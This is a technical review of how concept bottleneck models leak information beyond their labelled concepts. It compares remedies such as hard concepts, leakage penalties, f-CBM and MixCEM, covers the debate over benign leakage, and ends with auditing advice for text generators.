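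Independent training keeps the decimal concept scores but doesn't show them to the output predictor during training, so the predictor can't learn to use extra information encoded in them. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* used it as a baseline on both text and images. The independent model classified 86.6 per cent of AG News texts correctly, against 90.6 per cent for an ordinary network. On a task with 15 bird species, the figures were 66.2 and 91.3 per cent. The independent model's concepts-task leakage (CTL) on AG News was 0.028, compared with 0.244 for Bhan and colleagues' jointly trained CT-CBM.

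There are two reasons to be cautious about this baseline. With a larger network, its CTL on AG News was 0.922, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also prints the same four results for the independent model on two datasets, which looks like a copying mistake.

Lockhart and colleagues wanted to preserve the uncertainty about a concept that rounding removes. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps dropout on during inference, so each pass through the concept predictor switches off different units at random. They round the answer from each pass to yes or no, then give the output predictor the average. An input far from the boundary between yes and no gets the same answer every time, whatever its exact distance, while one near the boundary gets a mixture, which shows that the concept is uncertain.

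In one artificial dataset, the concept was impossible to determine for every point of one class. Ordinary hard concepts gave 51.9 per cent accuracy on the target, while averaging the yes-or-no answers gave 95.2 per cent. On the digit test with irrelevant concepts, where accuracy above about 50 per cent indicates leakage, averaging the yes-or-no answers gave 50.2 per cent. Averaging the soft scores over the passes still gave 64.9 per cent, so rounding has to come before averaging.

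These tests covered only artificial points and digit images. Near the boundary, the share of "yes" answers still depends on an input's distance from it, so an output predictor trained on those shares could learn to use some of the same information.

### Early remedies that model what is missing

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* also tried to recover the accuracy that hard concepts lose. Its autoregressive concept predictor predicts the concepts one at a time, using the input and the concepts it has already sampled. After sampling "fur", for example, it can make "scales" very unlikely. On the bird photographs, this raised species accuracy from 79.5 to 81.7 per cent, and the share of photographs with all 112 concepts correct from 68.0 to 81.4 per cent. On the hospital records, it predicted the warning score half a point better than the best soft model.

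The drawback was longer training. Based on the paper's timings, the bird model took about 4.6 hours to train, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. On the hospital records, training took about seven times as long.

The bird result could also have a less favourable explanation. The concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a network can get every concept right just by recognising the species. The share of photographs with every concept right (81.4 per cent) is almost identical to the species accuracy (81.7 per cent), which fits this explanation. If the network works this way, the yes-or-no values would contain no hidden information, but the units wouldn't be detecting wings and beaks separately.

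When the concept list is incomplete, the paper adds a side channel of 20 to 100 unlabelled yes-or-no units. A small extra network estimates these units from the labelled ones, so a user can turn the side channel off and get a prediction from the concepts alone. Accuracy matched a joint soft model's when the side channel was on, and matched that of a hard model with no side channel when it was off. Users can compare the two to see how much accuracy depends on unlabelled information, but they still can't interpret that information.

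### Penalising what the label does not cover

Almudévar and colleagues add the term that they found missing from the standard objective. For each training example, their model maximises

log q(y | z) + β Σ log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

where both sums run over the concepts. The first term rewards predicting the target y from all the units z, and the second rewards predicting each concept c_j from its own unit z_j. The third term is new. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the unit's distribution given the whole input x with a distribution that depends only on the true concept. The weights β and γ set the importance of the second and third terms.

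Each unit's value is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean depends on the image. For a yes-or-no concept, the third term pulls that mean towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The variances are equal, so the divergence is half the squared distance between the means.

Suppose the "fur" unit has a mean of 2.6 for cats and 3.4 for dogs, and both are equally common. Each mean is 0.4 from its target, so the penalty is 0.4²/2 = 0.08 nats, or about 0.115 bits. The penalty is an upper limit on the extra information in the unit, and the actual amount here is about 0.107 bits. Without noise, even a tiny difference between the two means could carry a full bit. Across 112 units, leaks of 0.1 bits each could still total as much as 11 bits, more than enough to identify a bird's species.

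The table compares the standard model with the model trained with the strongest penalty. Extra information is the average fraction by which the concept layer reduces uncertainty about unlisted, task-related attributes.

| Dataset | Extra information | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm images (MPI3D) | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Drawn scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
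| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The penalty worked very well on artificial scenes but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is still difficult on highly varied data. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

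On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty reduced the measured extra information to 2.5 per cent, yet the model still named every shape correctly. Since the listed concepts allow only about 30 per cent accuracy, the units must still have carried the shape. The measure did not detect this because it covers the floor and wall colours, not the shape. Accuracy fell to 32 per cent only with a stronger penalty. A developer who tunes γ should therefore check whether accuracy exceeds what the listed concepts allow, as well as measuring information about unlisted attributes.

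A related penalty appears to reduce leakage without lowering accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise everything the concept layer encodes about the input, I(X; C), while other terms reward information useful for the concepts and the target. They added the penalty to six kinds of image model. For the joint soft bird model, accuracy rose from 70.8 to as much as 72.7 per cent, and the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. On another photo dataset, aPY, the same kind of model's accuracy rose from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent.

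The method would rank first on these gains, but it isn't clear that it let less information through. A second score, which measures impurities spread over the whole concept layer, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated the information directly and found that standard concept bottleneck models compressed the input more than the penalised ones. They think the standard models discard useful information, which could explain the penalised models' better accuracy but not their lower impurity. The Oracle Impurity Score is also a weak guide here, since a hard, independently trained model scored 3.77, not far below the soft joint model's 4.69.

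### A leakage loss tested on text

Almudévar's and Galliamov's teams tested their penalties only on images. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes f-CBM, a classifier for text, images or both, which turns the CTL score into a training loss:

[ (I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)) / H(y) ]²

The loss is zero when the predicted concept ĉ_i carries as much information about the class y as the true concept c_i does. To estimate this information, f-CBM places a small bell curve on each score and adds them up, both within each class and overall. The estimate changes smoothly as the scores move, so training can reduce the loss. The weight on the loss starts at zero and grows, so the model can learn the concepts first.

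The paper shows the effect on a unit for "athletic performance" in news articles. Early in training, the unit's scores differed between articles on technology, music and food, although none of those subjects has much to do with athletics. Later, the scores for the three subjects were almost indistinguishable. Sports articles should still stand out.

f-CBM also replaces the linear output layer with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. This layer passes each concept score through a learned curve instead of multiplying it by a fixed weight, then adds the results. A reader can still plot what each concept contributes. Since the output layer can bend the scores itself, the concept predictor is under less pressure to distort them.

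| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, f-CBM | CTL, CT-CBM | CTL, independent | CTL, f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 0.244 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| DBpedia (text) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.448 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| N24News (text and images) | 98.5% | 97.7% | 0.377 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 15 bird species (text and images) | 91.3% | 79.3% | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

On the news and encyclopaedia texts, f-CBM nearly eliminated CTL and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But on the bird data, accuracy fell by 12 points, and with a larger network the independent model leaked less than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045).

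Low CTL is partly to be expected from a model trained to minimise it, and the loss, like the score, misses codes spread over two units. Two results that the loss doesn't target directly are better evidence. Information shared between concepts also fell, and on N24News f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

The paper tested the two components separately on N24News. The leakage loss reduced task leakage by 73 per cent and accuracy by 0.2 points. The new output layer cut leakage by 30 per cent and roughly halved the error in the concept scores.

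Adding both components to existing models had a less consistent effect on concept detection. For CT-CBM, concept error fell on both datasets tested. For the independent model, the table shows concept error rising by 15.7 per cent on N24News and falling by 10.5 per cent on DBpedia, but the text describes the opposite. The same table lists an 8.7 per cent gain in CT-CBM's accuracy on DBpedia from the additions. The baseline for that gain can't be the 99.3 per cent reported elsewhere in the paper, because the result would be above 100. The reduction in leakage is large enough to take seriously, but the concept detection experiments need to be rerun.

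The concept labels are also imperfect. For N24News, they are similarity scores from other models, so the penalty could remove useful information from a unit that detects a concept better than those models do.

### Reorganising the features

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2026, revised from an October 2025 version), Huang, Lai and Yue act on an earlier part of the network. An image network contains many filters, each responding to some visual pattern. Their method groups filters that respond alike, then rewards similarity within groups and differences between them. This is meant to make each concept depend on one coherent group instead of on scattered or mixed evidence.

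On the birds, their score for this organisation rose from 0.500 to 0.617. Concept accuracy stayed at about 91 per cent, and species accuracy rose from 65.3 to 68.7 per cent. When the researchers masked the background, species accuracy fell by 41.5 per cent of its original value, compared with 44.9 per cent for a standard model. The difference was larger on animals, where the drops were 28.6 and 40.0 per cent. These figures come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

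The method's output also responded more strongly to concept corrections than the output of a model with a vector for each concept. Huang and colleagues warn that this responsiveness doesn't directly measure leakage. A model can respond strongly to a unit whose decimals also encode other information. Training for good results after full correction, which Verghese and colleagues studied, doesn't show that less information leaks either. Huang and colleagues' method may still help with other problems, such as a "leg color" unit that relies on the background.

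### Random concepts as a control

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) suggests that accuracy alone should count for less in a ranking. When the researchers replaced the concepts for ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings such as "yeoxs", a model with linear layers before and after the concepts still scored over 85 per cent.

The concept layer multiplies the image's feature vector f(x) by a matrix W_c to get concept scores, and the output layer multiplies those by W_f to get class scores, so the output is W_f W_c f(x). The product W_f W_c is itself a single matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. With enough concepts, the output layer can undo the concept layer's mixing of the features.

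Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, which lowered accuracy with random strings by roughly 25 points on ImageNet100. To recover some accuracy with real concepts, they trained the output layer to imitate a classifier that works directly from the image features. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 per cent. The imitated classifier reached 91.3 per cent.

A drop of 25 points from 85.5 leaves accuracy at about 60 per cent, while guessing would give 1 per cent. The non-linear step therefore makes the choice of concepts matter, but much information still leaks through meaningless ones. Tapli and colleagues say that their imitation-trained models still need checking for leakage. The result isn't enough to rank this method first, but it is a good reason to retrain any supposedly leak-free model with random concepts and measure how far its accuracy falls.

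Other designs make it harder for random concepts to separate the classes. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the decision as a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. A tree with m branching points needs m times as many random concepts to separate the classes as a flat model does. This limits leakage through random concepts, but the proof doesn't cover a code that the model learns in training. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses a hierarchy and reports much less leakage, but it uses the class label in concept training. An auditor would have to check that this doesn't pass the class itself to the concept units, as happens in Sun and colleagues' text classifier.

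### The methods side by side

The rows use different measures and datasets, so each figure is comparable only with its own baseline, not with other rows. A model can also get a low leakage score because it ignores its concepts, as the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters* did.

| Method | What it restricts | Accuracy cost | Leakage reduction | Tested on text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | Decimals in the scores | 3 points on birds; 76 on MPI3D, where the list is incomplete | No code in the decimals if the reader sees the exact yes-or-no values used | No |
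| Independent training | What the output predictor can learn from the scores | 4 points on AG News; 25 on birds | CTL of 0.028 on AG News, against 0.244 for CT-CBM | Classification |
| Monte Carlo dropout (Lockhart and colleagues) | Decimals, except where the concept is uncertain | None compared with hard concepts | Digit test fell from 67.3% to 50.2% (chance is about 50%) | No |
| Autoregressive hard concepts | Decimals; also models links between concepts | 1 point on birds; about 5 times the training time | As for hard concepts | No |
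| Conditional penalty (Almudévar and colleagues) | Information in a unit beyond its own concept | 4 points on birds; 75 on MPI3D | From 28.1% to 0% on MPI3D; from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 | No |
| General penalty (Galliamov and colleagues) | All information about the input | None on birds; a gain of up to 2 points | Impurity from 4.69 to 2.0, but direct estimates conflict | No |
| f-CBM | Class information in each score | Under 1 point on text; 12 on birds | CTL of 0.005 on AG News, against 0.244 for CT-CBM | Classification |
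| Grouped filters (Huang and colleagues) | Organisation of image features | None in single runs | Not measured | No |
| Non-linear concept predictor (Tapli and colleagues) | Linear copying of the input | 6 points on ImageNet100 | Not measured; random strings still give about 60% | No |

For an image classifier with a complete concept list, hard concepts with an autoregressive predictor are the safest choice. For a text classifier, f-CBM has the best results so far, though I(Ŷ; X | M) would test it better than CTL does. With an incomplete list, every method must either give up the accuracy that came from leakage or send the missing information through a side channel.

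### What carries over to text generation

Much of what these methods rely on is missing when a language model generates text. Nobody has true labels for every concept at every token. The output is a sequence of choices among many thousands of tokens, and a side channel carries the information that the concepts can't.

So far, designers have mainly tried to separate that side channel from the labelled units. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training for this, and Madsen and colleagues penalise linear overlap. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes a model that fills in masked parts of protein sequences. Its training penalises the cosine similarity between a labelled and an unlabelled vector, which is zero when the vectors are at right angles.

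Vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. If the labelled vector is (a, 0) and the unlabelled one is (0, a), their cosine similarity is zero for every nonzero a, yet the value of a can be read from either vector. Penalizing cosine similarity therefore prevents one kind of duplication but can miss others.

A penalty can be zero simply because of how it is defined. Bing and Shao once trained their text generator with a loss meant to keep predictions for other attributes unchanged when one attribute's vector was replaced. Each prediction used only its own attribute's vector, so replacing another vector could not change it, and the loss was always zero. An auditor could easily have mistaken that zero in a training log for proof of separation. Deliberately breaking the separation and checking whether the loss rose would have exposed the problem.

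None of these methods removes leakage from the labelled units. The closest attempt is Steerling-8B, which adapts independent training by feeding in the annotator's labels part of the time. Madsen and colleagues measured how well the resulting concepts matched their labels, but not how much extra information the units carried.

The papers on the other remedies report no tests on generated text, and the obstacles differ:

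- Hard concepts would be easy to try, since a developer only has to round the labelled activations. The side channel would still carry unlabelled information, and the loss of detail might make the model depend on it more.
- An autoregressive predictor would have to go through Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts one by one for every token. It is realistic only for a short list, such as a few topics.
- Monte Carlo dropout needs several passes per token, which multiplies the cost of writing a long text.
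- The penalty from Almudévar and colleagues requires the true value of each concept. If the labels describe whole passages, it would push a "sports" unit towards the same value at "goal" and at "the", removing differences that a reader might want to see.
- f-CBM's loss needs enough examples of each class in a training batch, and most tokens are too rare. It could work on a property of the whole text, such as its topic.
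- Huang and colleagues' method groups the filters of an image network, and they say that a transformer would need a different unit of grouping.

A good first test would use a small generator with human labels for a few topics. Researchers could train a non-linear probe to predict the topic from the side channel, apply f-CBM's loss to the labelled units, and then train a new probe of the same kind. If the second probe predicts the topic better than the first, the loss has moved some of the information into the side channel instead of removing it.

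## Deciding whether remaining leakage is acceptable

Methods that reduce leakage usually leave some behind, and if the concept list is incomplete, removing the rest can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Most researchers treat the remaining leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is necessary and can be made harmless. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence, nearly all of which comes from image classifiers, and partly about what a concept layer is for.

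### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. Training can make the tumour grade unit encode information about the spread too.

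If the unit for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a clinician can't check a recommendation that depends on it, because the display doesn't show that information. Correcting the grade is also risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit gives 0.82 for a high-grade tumour that has not spread and 0.97 for one that has. If the model misclassifies a high-grade tumour as low-grade, the clinician sets the unit to 1. Because 1 is closer to 0.97 than to 0.82, the model may recommend treatment for a cancer that has spread, although she corrected only the grade.

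Leaked information can also include shortcuts, such as a scanner marking that happened to accompany serious cases in the training data. Parisini and colleagues cite research in which leakage helped attackers plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the output. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general. He is right that the problem is general, but catching shortcuts is one reason to use a concept layer, and a shortcut carried by unlabelled information doesn't show up there.

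### The case for keeping some

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that concept lists are almost always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get the missing information, I(Y; X | C), from the input some other way. He adds that a leak-free model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, so removing leakage lowers accuracy without giving readers a complete explanation.

The second part of this argument depends on what the reader wants explained. Even if the list of concepts is poor, a reader can work out the model's own answer from the displayed values when the concepts are hard and there is no side channel, but not when the model leaks.

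He also disputes the claim that leakage necessarily spoils interventions. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, several leaky models responded to corrections just as well as a nearly leak-free one did, while others hardly responded. With the usual, complete list of 112 concepts, all the leaky models improved when he corrected their concept predictions, though one improved only slightly.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

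Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ, and if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Taken together, the remainders (R) hold everything that the input reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given the rest of the layer, the part that a correction changes is as informative about the answer as the true concept is, given the other true concepts. Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the other concepts' representations, and C₋ᵢ for their true values.

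Suppose a model has to recognise zebras, tigers, horses and lions, all equally common, and its only concept is "striped". The species has two bits of entropy. "Striped" supplies one, and whether the animal has hooves supplies the other. If the remainder records only whether the animal has hooves, both conditions hold. When the model misreads a zebra as unstriped, it answers "horse", and correcting "striped" changes the answer to "zebra".

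If the remainder records the species, sufficiency still holds but localization fails. The remainder already determines the answer, so the "striped" part adds no information, and correcting it may not change the model's answer.

Even when both conditions hold, a reader who sees "striped: yes" still can't tell whether the animal is a zebra or a tiger, which are equally likely, so half of the information is hidden. Neither condition requires the remainder to be readable or limits what else it contains. Verghese and colleagues proved that the conditions also don't guarantee good corrections.

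The extra information also needs a place where corrections won't erase it. Correcting an ordinary labelled unit sets it to 0 or 1, which erases any extra information carried in its decimals. On an animal task that used 9 of 85 attributes, some jointly trained models without a separate place for the extra information were more accurate than the nearly leak-free models, but their accuracy dropped once concept corrections began. In practice, benign leakage usually requires a side channel or a whole vector for each concept.

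### Training with every concept set to its true value

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the usual training objective:

L_int = average of L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

For each training example, the method sets every concept to its true value c, leaves the remainder as the model computed it, and penalises wrong answers. In the animal example, the output predictor receives the correct value for "striped", so the remainder only has to supply the information about hooves.

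He proves that this loss leads to sufficiency under certain assumptions. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the average can't fall below

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the loss is lowest when I(Y; R | C) is as large as possible. The proof assumes that the output predictor is flexible enough and that a correction changes only the concept's own part of the representation. The second assumption is close to localization, so the proof doesn't show that training produces localization.

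Espinosa Zarlenga instead expects localization to emerge because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the concept values that the method supplies is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. To test this, he trained an ordinary network with the new loss but no concept loss, and treated 22 of its hidden units as concept units. These units detected the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.79 per cent, where chance is 50. This is decent support for the hypothesis, though models trained to predict the concepts scored much higher, at 93 to 94 per cent.

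The loss needs only one more pass through the output predictor. It added about 10 per cent to the training time of a concept embedding model.

### The 22-concept experiment

Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a classifier for 200 bird species with 22 labelled units, 500 unlabelled units and a linear output layer. He compared it with an independently trained model that has only the labelled units. That model still passes on continuous scores, so it is only nearly leak-free.

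For each species, he also listed the five units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Top-five overlap with the nearly leak-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly leak-free | 47.61% | 93.90% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| 500 unlabelled units, with the new loss | 73.31% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| 500 unlabelled units, without the new loss | – | – | 2.01 |

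The model with 500 unlabelled units detected the concepts about as well as the other model and gave the largest weights to nearly the same ones. It was also much more accurate, and it stayed more accurate throughout the corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why researchers should call only one of these models interpretable.

The 25.7-point gain may come from information that no label describes. The two models must have given different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs, although they detect the concepts about equally well. The experiment is good evidence that people can control such a model by correcting its concepts, but not that they can see everything that influences its output.

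The overlap in weights doesn't change this, because many small weights can matter as much as a few large ones. Suppose five labelled units have weights of 1 and 500 unlabelled units have weights of 0.1. If all the units vary independently and by the same amount, each group changes the species score by the same typical amount (√5 ≈ 2.2). The top-five list would contain only labelled units, even though half of the variation in the score came from the unlabelled ones.

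Good results after corrections don't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that poor results reliably indicate it, but that models with severe leakage can also do well. They describe one way this happens in concept embedding models, which give each concept one vector for "present" and another for "absent". Correcting a concept selects the vector that matches its true value. If training includes such corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector. Corrections then improve accuracy partly by selecting this extra information.

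Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others. They measured it in models trained with random corrections, not with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, so models trained with his loss may not have the same problem. But his loss also rewards good answers after correction, so those models are worth checking for it.

### How much of the accuracy requires leakage

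The bird experiment is also weaker evidence that leakage is necessary than it looks. Marcou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true concepts in a 22-concept bird task constructed the same way, and it reached 84.91 per cent accuracy. The short list therefore contains enough information to beat the leaky model's 73.31 per cent. The nearly leak-free model performs poorly largely because it predicts the concepts inaccurately.

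A better concept predictor could close some of that gap without leakage, but probably not all of it, because the species-wide labels can include features that are not visible in a particular photograph.

In animal classification, Marcou and colleagues got 76.20 per cent accuracy from the true values of only 9 of the 85 attributes, while an ordinary network reached 92.50 per cent. Even perfect prediction of those nine attributes would therefore leave a linear classifier less accurate than the network. Before accepting leakage, a developer should compare accuracy from the true concepts with that of an ordinary network, as Parisini and colleagues also recommend. If the true concepts predict the answer well, the concept predictor needs work, but if even a flexible classifier can't predict the answer from them, the list of concepts is too short.

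Espinosa Zarlenga answers the inspection problem by arguing that partial explanations are still useful. He points out that experts also explain their judgements incompletely, and that users can still see which known concepts a leaky model detected and correct them. He thinks a leak-free model offers at best the same partial explanation with much lower accuracy, and he struggles to see a reason to choose it.

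This is persuasive for a birdwatcher who wants the right species and some idea of why, but less so for someone who has to show that nothing else influenced a decision, since a partial explanation can't show that. In that case, Parisini and colleagues would accept that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model with the data available. But they say leakage may be acceptable in some uses of soft concept models, particularly if strong concept training has made the leaked information less important than the concepts.

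### When the inputs change

Leakage that is harmless on familiar inputs can become harmful on unfamiliar ones. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this by turning random pixels in photographs black or white. A person could still recognise many of the concepts and correct the model's predictions of them.

In standard concept bottleneck models, correcting every concept made accuracy the same on noisy photographs as on clean ones, as expected, because the output predictor then received the same numbers for both. In concept embedding models, accuracy remained much lower on noisy photographs even after every correction. A correction selects the right vector, but the model still computes that vector from the noisy image, so the leaked information remains distorted. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

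To prevent it, they developed MixCEM, which builds each concept's vector from a fixed part, the same for every image, and a part that depends on the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × image-dependent part

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept, and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps about 92 per cent of the image-dependent part when p is 0.99, but only about 3 per cent when p is 0.6. This works because predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. MixCEM also learns to answer correctly from the fixed parts and true concepts alone, which resembles L_int.

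On clean photographs with 22 bird concepts, MixCEM and a concept embedding model were almost equally accurate, at 74.54 and 74.42 per cent. With noise in 5 per cent of the pixels and no corrections, their accuracy fell to 29.69 and 24.08 per cent. MixCEM was slightly more robust but still lost most of its accuracy, so its main advantage comes when its concepts are corrected. On the task with nine animal attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM improved on concept embedding models by up to about 48 per cent when they corrected concepts in noisy images.

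They also propose a useful minimum standard. After someone corrects a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only those corrected values. A model that falls below this standard would do better without its leaked information. Among the tested designs for incomplete concept lists, only MixCEM usually met the standard on noisy images. It fell short on one dataset and briefly on another.

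Another experiment tested a shortcut, using backgrounds that revealed the species in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. With an incomplete concept list and every concept corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a concept embedding model designed to respond well to corrections. The design of the leaky path therefore affected how much the shortcut hurt accuracy, which makes it harder to treat shortcuts as separate from leakage.

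With MixCEM, nobody can correct a concept that the change has made unrecognisable, and distorted information may still get through. The formula reduces the image-dependent part only when the model is uncertain, so it offers little protection when the model is confidently wrong. Nobody has shown that the method works for text generation, where an unfamiliar input might be a new dialect or an unusually long prompt.

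### Letting a correction change the residual

The Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model from Marcou and colleagues updates its residual after each correction. By default, the residual has 20 binary units.

With 22 bird concepts, this model was 68.20 per cent accurate before corrections, compared with 47.87 per cent for a hard concept model and 64.77 per cent for a concept embedding model. With nine animal attributes, it reached 91.77 per cent, about the same as the concept embedding model and well above the 76.20 per cent possible with a linear classifier on the true concepts. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy rose above 90 per cent, compared with 84.91 per cent from the true concepts alone, so the residual still added information.

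The model was trained with a version of L_int, which proved important in a stress test with 500 residual units. Correcting the concepts hardly changed the model's accuracy when it was trained without this loss, whereas with the loss it responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 units.

The benefit of updating the residual is harder to judge because the published comparisons don't include a version with the same loss and a fixed residual. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the update may do little if the model doesn't learn strong links between concepts and residual units within individual images. On the animal data, the first few corrections made overall concept detection slightly worse, but further corrections improved it.

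### Choosing by purpose

If the bottleneck is meant to let people correct the model's errors, leakage is acceptable as long as corrections reliably help. An auditor should test partial corrections as well as full ones, include unfamiliar inputs such as noisy scans or text from a new source, and compare the model with a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. If the model does worse than that classifier, the leaked information is hurting its performance. L_int or a gate like MixCEM's may help, but the auditor should then repeat the tests.

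Someone who only wants to steer a text generator toward a more formal tone doesn't need to read everything in its side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga compares this to sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for features in a language model's hidden states that each respond to one concept. He regards steering with such features as a form of benign leakage. Leakage in the steered unit is more of a problem. If a "formal" unit also encodes the writer's gender, making a letter more formal could change how it refers to the writer. The auditor should check that the requested property changes at ordinary activation levels and that names, facts and recommendations stay the same.

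When the displayed concepts are used to explain a decision, the explanation has to account for that particular decision, not just for most decisions. One practical check is to rerun the model with the labelled units rounded to the displayed yes-or-no values and the side channel set to its average. If the answer stays the same, the displayed concepts are enough to produce it. If the answer changes, the explanation should be presented as partial. An organisation that has to explain every decision can send those cases to a person or use a model with hard concepts and no side channel. It should also measure how often the answer changes, since a system that can explain only half of its refusals may not be suitable.

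The least leakage is acceptable when the goal is to **rule out a hidden influence**, and a low average leakage score is not enough to show that there is none. Suppose the displayed concepts determine a yes-or-no decision, except that a hidden trigger reverses one decision in 10,000 at random. The remaining uncertainty about the output is only about 0.0015 bits, and a test set of 5,000 cases has a 61 per cent chance of containing no reversal.

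Hard concepts without a side channel stop information from reaching the output by hidden routes, but an influence can still act through the displayed values, as an applicant's religion acted through the written reasoning in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test. An auditor who suspects a particular influence should change only that detail in many inputs and compare the resulting concepts and decisions. This test also works on models without a concept layer. If hard concepts make the model too inaccurate to use, the auditor can still test a more accurate one for the influences that matter most, although the test can't rule out influences that nobody thought to check.
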